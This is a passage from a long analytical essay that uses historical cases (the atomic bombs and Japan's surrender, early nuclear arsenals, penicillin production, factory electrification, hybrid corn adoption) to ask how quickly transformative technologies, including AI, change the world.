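The dates are also evidence against patents as the main cause. American manufacturers and the government agreed on 24 July 1917 to share the Wright and Curtiss patents in a common pool, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a study of the body that ran it. The DC-3, an airliner that could cover its costs by carrying passengers, first flew more than eighteen years later. Even if secrecy and lawsuits delayed aviation by five years, that would leave nearly thirty years between the first flight and the DC-3 unexplained.

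## Did the first atomic bombs change strategy as much as they changed explosive power?

American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American bombers dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan's emperor announced the surrender on 15 August. The bomb seems to have changed the world within a month, whereas aeroplanes took more than thirty years to make a profit from carrying passengers, and people who expect sudden change from AI often cite the bomb for this reason. But historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, and for several years afterwards the United States had too few of them to win a major war.

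### Energy, cost and damage

The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 4,500 times its own weight. The best chemical explosives released as much as about twice their weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, not to the chain reaction. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of plutonium releases about as much energy as 17,000 tonnes of TNT, but only about a kilogram of the bomb's plutonium split. Almost all the rest of the weight was the explosives, metal and casing needed to split it, so the whole bomb released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, not millions.

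The evidence that the first atomic bombs brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar is thin. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 2014 dollars, using a price from around 1920. One more Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is spread over the first nine bombs. The TNT price leaves out casings and fuses, which makes TNT look cheaper than it was. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million.

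Energy also overstates the damage. The distance at which a blast can flatten a house grows with the cube root of the energy released, so the area grows with the two-thirds power:

area flattened ∝ energy^(2/3).

By this rule, one explosion of 16,000 tons flattens as much ground as about 635 one-ton bombs that fall without overlapping, because most of its energy goes into destroying the centre many times over. The rule covers only blast, and at Hiroshima heat and fire did much of the damage. Bombers also scattered their loads and hit the same places twice. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry that sent investigators to Japan after the war, accounted for these factors when it estimated what a conventional raid would have needed to do the same harm.

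| | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 1,667 tons of bombs, mostly incendiary | One atomic bomb | One atomic bomb |
| Area destroyed | 15 square miles | Over 4 square miles | Under 2 square miles |
| Killed and injured | About 185,000 | 110,000–120,000 | About 80,000 |
| B-29 bombers needed with ordinary bombs | About 280 (actual raid) | 220 (estimate) | 125 (estimate) |

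The Tokyo fire raid burned more than twice as much ground as both atomic bombs together and caused about as many casualties. Later counts of deaths from the atomic bombs are higher than the Survey's, partly because people kept dying from radiation.

The estimate for Hiroshima included 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. At the TNT price above, the explosive in them would have cost about $22 million, against $335 million for one more atomic bomb. An ordinary raid would also have needed 219 more bombers and their crews, but Japan's defences were so weak that few would have been lost. The Americans lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 sorties during the March fire raids, and at that rate a raid by 220 bombers would have lost about three. The ability to destroy a city with one aircraft mattered far more against an enemy who could shoot down many bombers.

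The bomb did not stop Hiroshima's industry either. According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, the large factories on the edge of the city, which made 74 per cent of Hiroshima's industrial output, could have resumed nearly normal production within 30 days. Trains were running through the city two days after the attack.

### The surrender

The six members of the Supreme War Council directed Japan's war and could act only if they all agreed. They were Prime Minister Suzuki, Foreign Minister Togo, Army Minister Anami, Navy Minister Yonai, and the two chiefs of staff, Umezu and Toyoda. On 26 July the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Potsdam Proclamation. Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, argues that Japan's leaders thought they could get better terms only by persuading the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, to mediate, or by making an American invasion so bloody that Washington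 would settle.

| Date (Tokyo) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 7 August | The cabinet meets, and the army insists on waiting for an investigation |
| 8 August | The emperor tells Togo to end the war soon, and Suzuki asks for a council meeting |
| 9 August, before dawn | The Soviet Union invades Manchuria |
| 9 August, morning | The council meets, hears of Nagasaki during the discussion and splits over terms |
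| 10 August, before dawn | The emperor chooses surrender on one condition, that he keep his position |
| 14 August | The emperor accepts the Allies' reply |

The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank consider the bombs the main reason Japan surrendered, and part of their evidence predates the Soviet attack. On 8 August, according to Togo, the emperor said that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. In his 1973 memoirs, Suzuki's cabinet secretary wrote that Suzuki told him that night he would speak about ending the war at the next day's council, because they now knew the bomb was atomic. The secretary's 1964 memoirs contradict this timing. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters, Asada argues that the shock of the bomb moved the emperor, who had scientific training, and that only the emperor's decision made the generals accept surrender.

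The emperor's words at the time also suggest that the bombs mattered more than the Soviet attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), which supports the same view, lists the reasons he gave on 10 August: the situation at home, poor preparations against invasion, and the destructiveness of atomic and conventional bombing. It finds no evidence that he mentioned the Soviet attack. His broadcast of 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet Union.

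His message to the armed forces two days later did the opposite. The essay explains that commanders in China and Southeast Asia, who at first announced that they would not surrender, had little reason to fear atomic bombs but could see the danger from the Soviet army. This is plausible, but it also weakens the broadcast as evidence, because the emperor may have chosen the reasons he gave there to suit the public.

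Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian of Russia, thinks the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007), he points out that the Japanese government did not change its policy after Hiroshima. On 7 August the cabinet decided to protest against the bomb and send investigators. Togo then cabled his ambassador in Moscow, urging him to get an answer about mediation. On 8 August the emperor said Japan should not miss a chance to end the war by bargaining for better terms. Asada takes this to mean bargaining with the Allies, but Hasegawa replies that Japan was then bargaining only with Moscow. In *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2023), Hasegawa still rejects the view that the bombs had an immediate and direct effect on the decision.

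The timing of the council meeting supports this view less strongly than it seems to. The six did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but they met within hours of the Soviet attack. However, Suzuki had already asked for a meeting on 8 August, and his staff could not arrange one until the next morning because some military leaders had other commitments. Hasegawa replies that the meeting of 9 August needed a new summons, which officials issued with an urgency they had not shown before. The delay suggests that the generals did not treat Hiroshima as an emergency, but it can't show what the council would have decided on 9 August if the Soviet Union had stayed neutral.

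Wilson argues on strategic grounds that the Soviet attack on 9 August mattered more than Hiroshima. After Hiroshima, Japan could still hope for Soviet mediation or a last battle, but the attack ended both hopes. The Soviet Union could not mediate a war it was fighting, and Japan had moved its troops south to meet the Americans, leaving only two divisions and a brigade to defend the northern island of Hokkaido. Wilson also doubts that Hiroshima stood out from earlier bombings. American bombers attacked 25 other Japanese cities in the three weeks before it, and eight of them suffered greater damage, although none had as many casualties.

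Asada replies that the army had watched the Soviet build-up and expected an attack. Hasegawa shows that the general staff was divided. At the end of July one colonel warned that the Soviet Union might attack as early as 10 August, but another thought Stalin would wait, and his view prevailed. But the Soviet attack did not persuade the generals to surrender either. Umezu told the conference on the night of 9 August that Soviet entry was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan for a last battle. His deputy, Kawabe, wrote in his diary that day that Japan had to keep fighting.

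The best contemporary evidence for the Soviet Union's role in Japan's surrender comes from 13 August, when Suzuki refused to delay surrendering because, he said, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea. He wanted to end the war while Japan could still deal with the United States.

Others stress the naval blockade. In *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993), the political scientist Robert Pape argued that Japan's leaders gave up because they could no longer defend the home islands, not because bombing had killed so many civilians. He argued that the blockade had crippled the forces meant to repel an invasion, and that the Soviet attack confirmed the defence would fail. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that oil imports had stopped by April 1945 and that industrial output in July was about 40 per cent of its 1944 peak. It concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered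 by the end of the year, and probably by 1 November, even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion.

That conclusion relied heavily on what Japanese leaders told investigators after the war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds no record that any of the eight most powerful men in Japan proposed surrender terms before the bombing of Hiroshima. But it accepts that blockade and bombing made the emperor's circle afraid of a popular revolt. Yonai privately called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from heaven because they let the government surrender without admitting that fear.

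The two shocks came less than three days apart, so nobody can observe the effect of either alone. Kawabe said in 1949 that he could not tell which had been more decisive. The surviving records are also poor, because the Japanese government destroyed many of them before the occupation. The bombs probably helped persuade the emperor to surrender, but Japan had already lost most of its fuel, its merchant ships and control of its skies.

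### An arsenal without bombs

The United States had used almost all its atomic bombs by the time Japan surrendered. The American figures below come from counts the government has declassified, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | About 5 |
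| 1955 | 2,422 | About 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | About 1,600 |

Even these small early numbers may be too high. AI Impacts cites a third-hand count of nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests, five of which had already exploded.

The historian David Rosenberg used declassified military records in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) to show that even the 50 bombs of 1948 would have been difficult to deploy. None was ready to use, and assembling one took a team of 39 men more than two days. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds, so the ground crew had to put it in a pit, roll the bomber over it and hoist it into the bomb bay. Until the end of 1948 only about thirty B-29s could carry the bomb, and all of them belonged to one group in New Mexico.

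If all 50 bombs had reached their targets and each had destroyed 4 square miles, as at Hiroshima, they would have destroyed about 200 square miles. American bombers had burned more than 177 square miles of Japanese cities in five months with ordinary bombs. The 200-square-mile estimate is high, because Japanese houses burned unusually easily and Soviet fighters would have shot down some of the bombers.

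In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reached a similarly sober view of a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. But it did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

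### Berlin and Korea

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none could carry an atomic bomb. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down. They may have feared the bomb, but they may also have feared another long war with a country that had just helped to win the last one.

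The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The United States still had about sixty times as many warheads, but this lead did not deter North Korea or stop China from sending a large army that autumn. Truman moved atomic weapons to the Pacific in 1951 but never used them. His advisers saw few good targets in Korea and wanted to keep the bombs for a war in Europe, and allies such as Britain opposed their use.

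President Eisenhower later claimed that his nuclear threats had helped bring about the 1953 Korean armistice. Historians doubt this, partly because Stalin had died that March and the new Soviet leaders wanted to end the war. The clearest benefit of the American nuclear monopoly was probably in Western Europe, where it made an American promise of protection more credible after most American troops had gone home.

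### When both sides could lose

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear weapons transformed strategy by making both sides vulnerable. Before them, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The United States fought across the Pacific for three years before it could burn Tokyo, and by then Japan could do almost nothing in return. If both sides can destroy each other whatever happens on the battlefield, winning there no longer protects a country from destruction.

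This requires weapons that survive a surprise attack. If a country has *N* warheads that can reach its enemy, a share *s* survives the enemy's first strike and a share *p* of those gets through his defences, then

warheads that arrive in retaliation = *N* × *s* × *p*.

Suppose one warhead in ten survives an enemy's first strike and half of those get through its defenses. A country with 5 warheads would land a quarter of a warhead on average, a risk that a reckless enemy might accept. A country with 300 would land 15, enough to destroy 15 cities. Jervis argued that beyond some such number, extra warheads make little political difference. He expected the superpowers to avoid war with each other, have fewer serious crises and find it easier to defend what they held than to take something new.

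Some strategists foresaw this very early. Bernard Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars rather than win them. But the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and until the mid-1950s it had few aircraft that could reach American cities and return. Even in 1960 it had fewer than 200 long-range bombers and a handful of intercontinental missiles.

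| Measure | What happened in 1945 | By 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight, compared with TNT | Jumped from about 2 to 4,500 | About 5 million in the most efficient hydrogen bomb |
| Damage one bomber could do | Jumped to that of 220 bombers | Much greater again, with hydrogen bombs |
| Explosive power per dollar | No clear gain | Probably much higher, as production grew and hydrogen bombs arrived |
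| American warheads | 2 at the end of the year | 18,638 |
| Soviet ability to strike American cities | None | Real, but possibly not secure against a first strike |

American warheads doubled about every 14 months on average over those 15 years. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that mutual vulnerability was harder to achieve and easier to lose than Jervis thought. They point out that both superpowers kept building weapons to destroy each other's arsenals long after 1960, which would have made little sense if each had believed that retaliation was certain. Jervis thought these programmes were a mistake by leaders who still thought about war in pre-nuclear terms. Whether he was right depends largely on how many Soviet missiles and submarines the United States could have found and destroyed, which is still hard to establish.

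## What delays the effects of an invention that already works?

The first atomic bombs worked, but the United States needed several years to build enough of them for a major war. Similarly, doctors knew by 1942 that penicillin could save lives, but there was too little of it until 1944. Electric motors were easy to buy from the 1890s, but American factories gained little from them until the 1920s. The factories lacked complementary inputs, the other things a technology needs to produce large gains, such as suitable buildings and cheap power.

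### Too little penicillin

In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria near it on a culture plate in his London laboratory. He named the active substance penicillin but could not purify it, and it soon lost its strength. For ten years few people tried to turn it into a drug.

A team at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began working on the problem in 1939. Their colleague Norman Heatley acidified the mould's broth and shook it with a solvent, which dissolved the penicillin. He then moved the penicillin back into slightly alkaline water, leaving most of the impurities behind. Freeze-drying turned the solution into a stable powder.

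In May 1940 the team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the other four were dead. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, with penicillin. He began to recover, but the penicillin ran out after a few days, even though the team reused some extracted from his urine, and he died.

The penicillin mould grew only on the surface of its broth, so Heatley raised it in hundreds of shallow ceramic vessels. According to the American Chemical Society's history of the drug, treating one patient with blood poisoning took the penicillin from 2,000 litres of broth. To make ten times as much, the team would have needed ten times as many vessels and people to tend them.

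American researchers and companies removed this limit. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould produced far more penicillin when fed corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. Engineers then learned to grow the mould throughout a deep tank of broth by stirring the liquid and pumping in sterile air. In March 1944 Pfizer, which already made other chemicals by fermentation, opened a plant in Brooklyn with fourteen tanks of about 7,500 gallons each.

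Penicillin was scarce at first, according to the notes to AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020). In March 1942 one American patient used half of all the penicillin made in the country, and by June there was enough for ten patients. Two years later there were 2.3 million doses for the invasion of Normandy.

Syphilis gives a sense of what these quantities meant. In 1943 John Mahoney and his colleagues, doctors at a US government hospital, cured four patients with early syphilis by giving them 1.2 million units each over eight days. The number of people whom doctors can treat is

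people treated = the smaller of (patients who need the drug, output / units per course).

American authorities recorded roughly half a million cases of syphilis a year in the early 1940s. The output figures below come from the American Chemical Society.

| Year | US penicillin output | Syphilis courses this could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 billion units | 17,500 |
| 1944 | 1,663 billion units | 1.4 million |
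| 1945 | Over 6,800 billion units | 5.7 million |

All the penicillin produced in 1943 could have treated only 3 or 4 per cent of that year's syphilis cases. Output in 1944 was 79 times as large, but the armed forces had priority, and doctors also needed the drug for wounds and pneumonia. American pharmacies began general sales in March 1945. Histories of the drug often give its price as about $20 a dose in 1943 and 55 cents in 1946.

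AI Impacts repeats a figure of 646 billion units a year for June 1945, which doesn't fit these totals. The figure is probably the output for a month.

### Why deaths from syphilis did not drop suddenly

Deaths from syphilis fell fastest in about 1940, before doctors had penicillin, and even that drop equaled only five years of progress at the previous rate. If supply had been the only obstacle, deaths should have fallen abruptly after 1944, once doctors had the drug. The US Surgeon General launched a national campaign of testing and treatment in 1938, which may explain part of the early fall, but AI Impacts finds the timing strange and suspects it has missed something.

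Recorded cases of syphilis also fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years without a large break in the trend. The biggest single change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress. This result is weak because the data start in 1941, so there are only three years of earlier trend to compare with.

The older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 per cent of the patients who finished it. But a course took about a year and could poison them, and perhaps only a quarter received enough to be cured, which makes about 23 cures for every 100 people who started. Nearly everyone could finish a course of penicillin, and early results suggested that it worked in 60 to 85 per cent of them. On these figures, penicillin cured about three or four times as many of the people who started treatment. The comparison is rough, because the studies may have defined success differently.

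Penicillin was a large improvement, but treatment still required more than the drug itself. One early method involved sixty or more injections in seven and a half days, so patients had to stay in hospital. Outpatient treatment became practical only in 1945, when doctors began to mix penicillin with oil and beeswax so that the body absorbed it slowly.

The slow course of syphilis also made the fall in deaths more gradual. The disease usually kills people ten to thirty years after they catch it. Many of those who died in the late 1940s had therefore caught it in the 1920s, and a late cure could not always repair the damage. Even a perfect drug given to every new patient in 1944 would have taken decades to have its full effect on deaths.

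### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economist Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a technology held back by its surroundings. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He pointed out that in 1899, about two decades after Edison's electric lamp, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines. Motors took about two more decades to supply half of that power.

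The slow start had much to do with how a steam-powered factory worked. A single engine turned long iron line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to every machine, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, the whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

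Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' reports from the time to trace how electricity replaced this arrangement in three steps. Edison first sold electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. The first electric factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept all the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

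Group drive, which spread from the 1890s, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could shut down one department without stopping the others and put related machines near each other. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company, a bicycle maker, built a factory with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from one central shaft.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, while group drive used one motor for several machines. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines because its motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. A shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group, but a machine's own motor had to meet that machine's peak. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine turned its line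 shafts with electric motors until 1962.

The important gains from unit drive came from factory layout and had little to do with saving energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so this lowered total costs by at most 0.75 per cent. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install travelling cranes to move materials and use floor space that had only been good for storage. An engineering professor reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. His examples came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify and were pleased with the result, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

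A manufacturer needed a new building to get most of the gains from electric power. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say that firms adopted slowly mainly because replacing old factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose a steam-powered factory makes a product for $100, of which $85 is wages, materials and fuel and $15 is the cost of the building and machines. An electric factory would make it for $90, including the building and machines. A new firm would build the electric factory, but the owner of the steam factory has already spent the $15 and can keep producing for $85, so he keeps the old factory until it wears out or he needs more capacity.

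Electricity also had to become cheaper. Most early electric factories generated their own, and regional utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, when states took over regulating the utilities from towns. Investment in new plants boomed in the 1920s.

| Year | Share of factory drive from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
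|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share rose by roughly 25 percentage points a decade throughout this period, but output per hour rose by 14 and 12 per cent in the first two decades and by 72 per cent in the third. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years and then rose by half. Motors spread steadily, while their apparent effect on productivity came late and fairly suddenly. This fits the idea that electricity raised productivity once manufacturers had rebuilt their factories, but other changes could also have produced the surge.

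Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. In American manufacturing, it was less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. David linked about half of this acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity.

David's later work with Gavin Wright puts more weight on the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think these changes combined with electrification to produce the surge in productivity. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries, which suggests a general cause,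 but either the labour market or electrification could have had such a broad effect. They also found that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more, which suggests that electric motors did contribute.

Jack Triplett, another economist, questioned the parallel between electricity and computers in 1999. He noted that steam and water power survived for decades beside electricity, whereas computers soon replaced earlier calculating machines. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, but it slowed again after about 2004. David himself was cautious about how far his example applied. He wrote in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that such transitions usually take decades and that nothing guarantees a good result, because firms can spend heavily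 on methods they later abandon.

### Paying for the change before measuring the gain

Reorganising a factory or an office takes people away from producing goods and services. Statistics show the drop in output but usually miss the value of the new methods. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that measured productivity therefore falls below its true level when firms start to adopt a major technology and rises above it later.

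Take a firm with 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work and train their colleagues instead of making goods. The new methods then earn the firm an extra $400,000 a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including the new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
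| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | $10.4 million | $104,000 | $10.4 million |

The firm put $2 million of work into an asset that returns 20 per cent a year. A statistician who counted only the goods would miss this investment and report a 10 per cent fall in productivity, then a rise to 4 per cent above the starting level. If the asset is worth what it cost, the firm's total factor productivity never changed, because the extra output in year 3 is the return on the unrecorded investment.

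For a whole economy, the size of the error in any year is

true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *i* × (*g*_I − *g*_K),

where *m* is the full value of the assets a firm gains for each dollar of recorded investment in the technology, *i* is that investment as a share of output, *g*_I is its growth rate and *g*_K is the growth rate of capital. Suppose each recorded dollar comes with two unrecorded ones, so *m* is 3. If investment in the technology is 1 per cent of output and growing by 40 per cent a year, while capital grows by 3 per cent, statistics understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.37, or about 0.7 percentage points. Later, if the investment has reached 5 per cent of output and stopped growing, they overstate it by 0.3 points. When both grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

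*m* is hard to estimate because nobody records the missing investment. The study infers it from share prices. If a firm's market value exceeds what it has visibly invested, the study attributes the difference to unrecorded assets and the cost of adjusting to new equipment. Each dollar of research and development capital was associated with about $1.90 to $3 of market value. An earlier study it cites put the figure for computers at nearly $12, with a standard error of about $4.

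In the 2021 published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures show, once intangible investment linked to computers and software is included. The gap had widened from 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004, or by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is too little to explain the whole slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. The method infers intangible investment from share prices, which also reflect monopoly profits and investors' enthusiasm, so it could count these as valuable reorganisation. The effect of AI-related investment was still small in their data, though growing.

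McElheran, Yang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI for industrial uses had lower productivity and profits in the short run. Older firms lost the most, and about a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning established methods of managing production. Surviving factories that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time. Factories that failed are missing from the later figures, so the eventual gains look better than a new adopter should expect.

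### When the wait is short

David's list of complementary inputs includes buildings and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits. If people can work on the missing inputs at the same time, the delay is about as long as the slowest one takes. The delay was long for electric motors because factory buildings last for decades, but short for the transatlantic telegraph of 1866 because everything else was already in place.

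Software can spread even faster when users already have the equipment and network connections it needs. The video-meeting company Zoom reported about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020, when governments were closing offices and schools because of the pandemic. The program had existed for years, but Zoom could meet the sudden demand within weeks only because people already had computers, cameras and broadband at home. This jump in use is much weaker evidence of a jump in output, since firms that moved their meetings online still had to work out how to organise and supervise people who were at home.

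Broader evidence suggests that technologies now reach new countries sooner. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships and under ten years for the internet. Part of this difference arises because the data stop in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than 20 years. But mobile phones did reach nearly every country within about 25 years of the first commercial network, so the cutoff can't explain the whole difference.

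Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives, but falling further behind in how widely people use it. A technology's first use is also a poor guide to when its benefits come. Measured by first use, American factories adopted electric power within about a year of Edison's first sales, almost four decades before the productivity surge of the 1920s.

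## When does gradual improvement lead to sudden adoption?

A technology that improves gradually can spread suddenly if its potential users are alike, but differences among them slow its spread. Zoom's daily participants multiplied twentyfold in three months, though the software had not improved abruptly, because its new users all needed the same thing in the same few weeks. Electric motors also improved gradually, but American factories took about four decades to switch to them because owners had buildings of different ages and paid different prices for power.

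### A threshold for each user

Suppose a technology's performance per dollar doubles every *T* years, so that after *t* years it has doubled *t*/*T* times. Each user adopts when this number passes a personal threshold. Performance can mean range, as for aircraft crossing the Atlantic, or reliability, or anything else that users need. If thresholds follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with average *m* and standard deviation σ, both counted in doublings, then

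share of users who have adopted = Φ((*t*/*T* − *m*) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The adoption curve is therefore the distribution of thresholds, added up from the lowest to the highest as performance rises. One tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average and one tenth lies more than 1.28 above it, so

time from 10 to 90 per cent adoption = 2.56 × σ × *T*.

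The average threshold affects only when the change happens. The table shows how much the spread of thresholds matters if performance per dollar doubles every two years.

| Spread of thresholds (σ) | Middle two thirds of thresholds, as multiples of the median | Time from 10 to 90 per cent | Users who adopt in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings | 0.84 to 1.19 | 1.3 years | 68% |
| 0.5 doublings | 0.71 to 1.41 | 2.6 years | 38% |
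| 1 doubling | 0.5 to 2 | 5.1 years | 20% |
| 2 doublings | 0.25 to 4 | 10.3 years | 10% |

In the earlier parcel drone example, every customer lived the same distance from the depot, so the spread was zero and use jumped from no customers to all of them.

This model assumes that people buy as soon as a purchase would pay, but a buyer who expects a cheaper machine next year may wait. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, describes a model he developed with Olsen in which a firm buys a long-lasting machine once

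yearly benefit = yearly interest on the price + fall in price expected over the year.

At 5 per cent interest, a $1,000 machine has to earn $50 a year to be worth buying if its price is stable, but $350 if the firm expects the price to drop by $300 that year. Fast improvement therefore gives buyers a reason to wait. If the price unexpectedly settled at $1,000, every firm that would earn between $50 and $350 a year from the machine would have reason to buy at once, so adoption could surge just as improvement stopped.

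### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches began the statistical study of adoption with hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing selected inbred lines. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn, and American farmers began planting them on a large scale in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and in smaller districts. Each curve described adoption in one place by its starting date, speed and final level.

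Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed regional differences in when farmers began adopting hybrid corn mainly to seed supply. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different climates and soils, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed. Hybrids reached 10 per cent of corn land in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois in 1936, but only after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia, where a lack of suitable seed explained much of the apparent reluctance to adopt them.

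Once seed was available, hybrid corn went from 12 to 88 per cent of corn land in about four years in the fastest areas and took twice as long or more in slower ones. Griliches attributed most of the difference in speed to profit. Because hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, a farmer who grew 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one who grew 20 gained only 3 or 4. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total. A larger gain gave farmers a stronger reason to switch and was easier to notice on a small trial plot. Almost all farmers first tried hybrids on only part of their corn land.

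The final levels of adoption fit the idea of thresholds well. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent. Yields there were so low and variable that hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

David objects that Griliches never explained why farmers in a single area did not all switch at once. Farmers who planted hybrids needed more fertiliser, often more water and weed control, and enough cash or credit to buy new seed after a failed harvest, so a farmer who knew all about hybrid corn could still sensibly refuse it. The speed of a curve also depends on the area it covers. A national curve combines places that started more than a decade apart, so it climbs more slowly than the curve for Iowa. Reading its slope as a measure of profit would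 lead to the wrong conclusion that the seed was worth less to farmers in the country as a whole. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve in which time alone drives adoption.

### The reaper and the size of a farm

The mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, goes back to the start of the nineteenth century, but the first American patents that led to commercial production date from 1833 and 1834. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) reports that Cyrus McCormick, who became the leading maker, sold two reapers in 1840 and 29 in 1843. In 1859 his company sold more than 5,000.

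In 1966 David proposed that most American farms had been too small for the machine. A reaper cost its owner the same however much grain he grew, so

break-even acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage).

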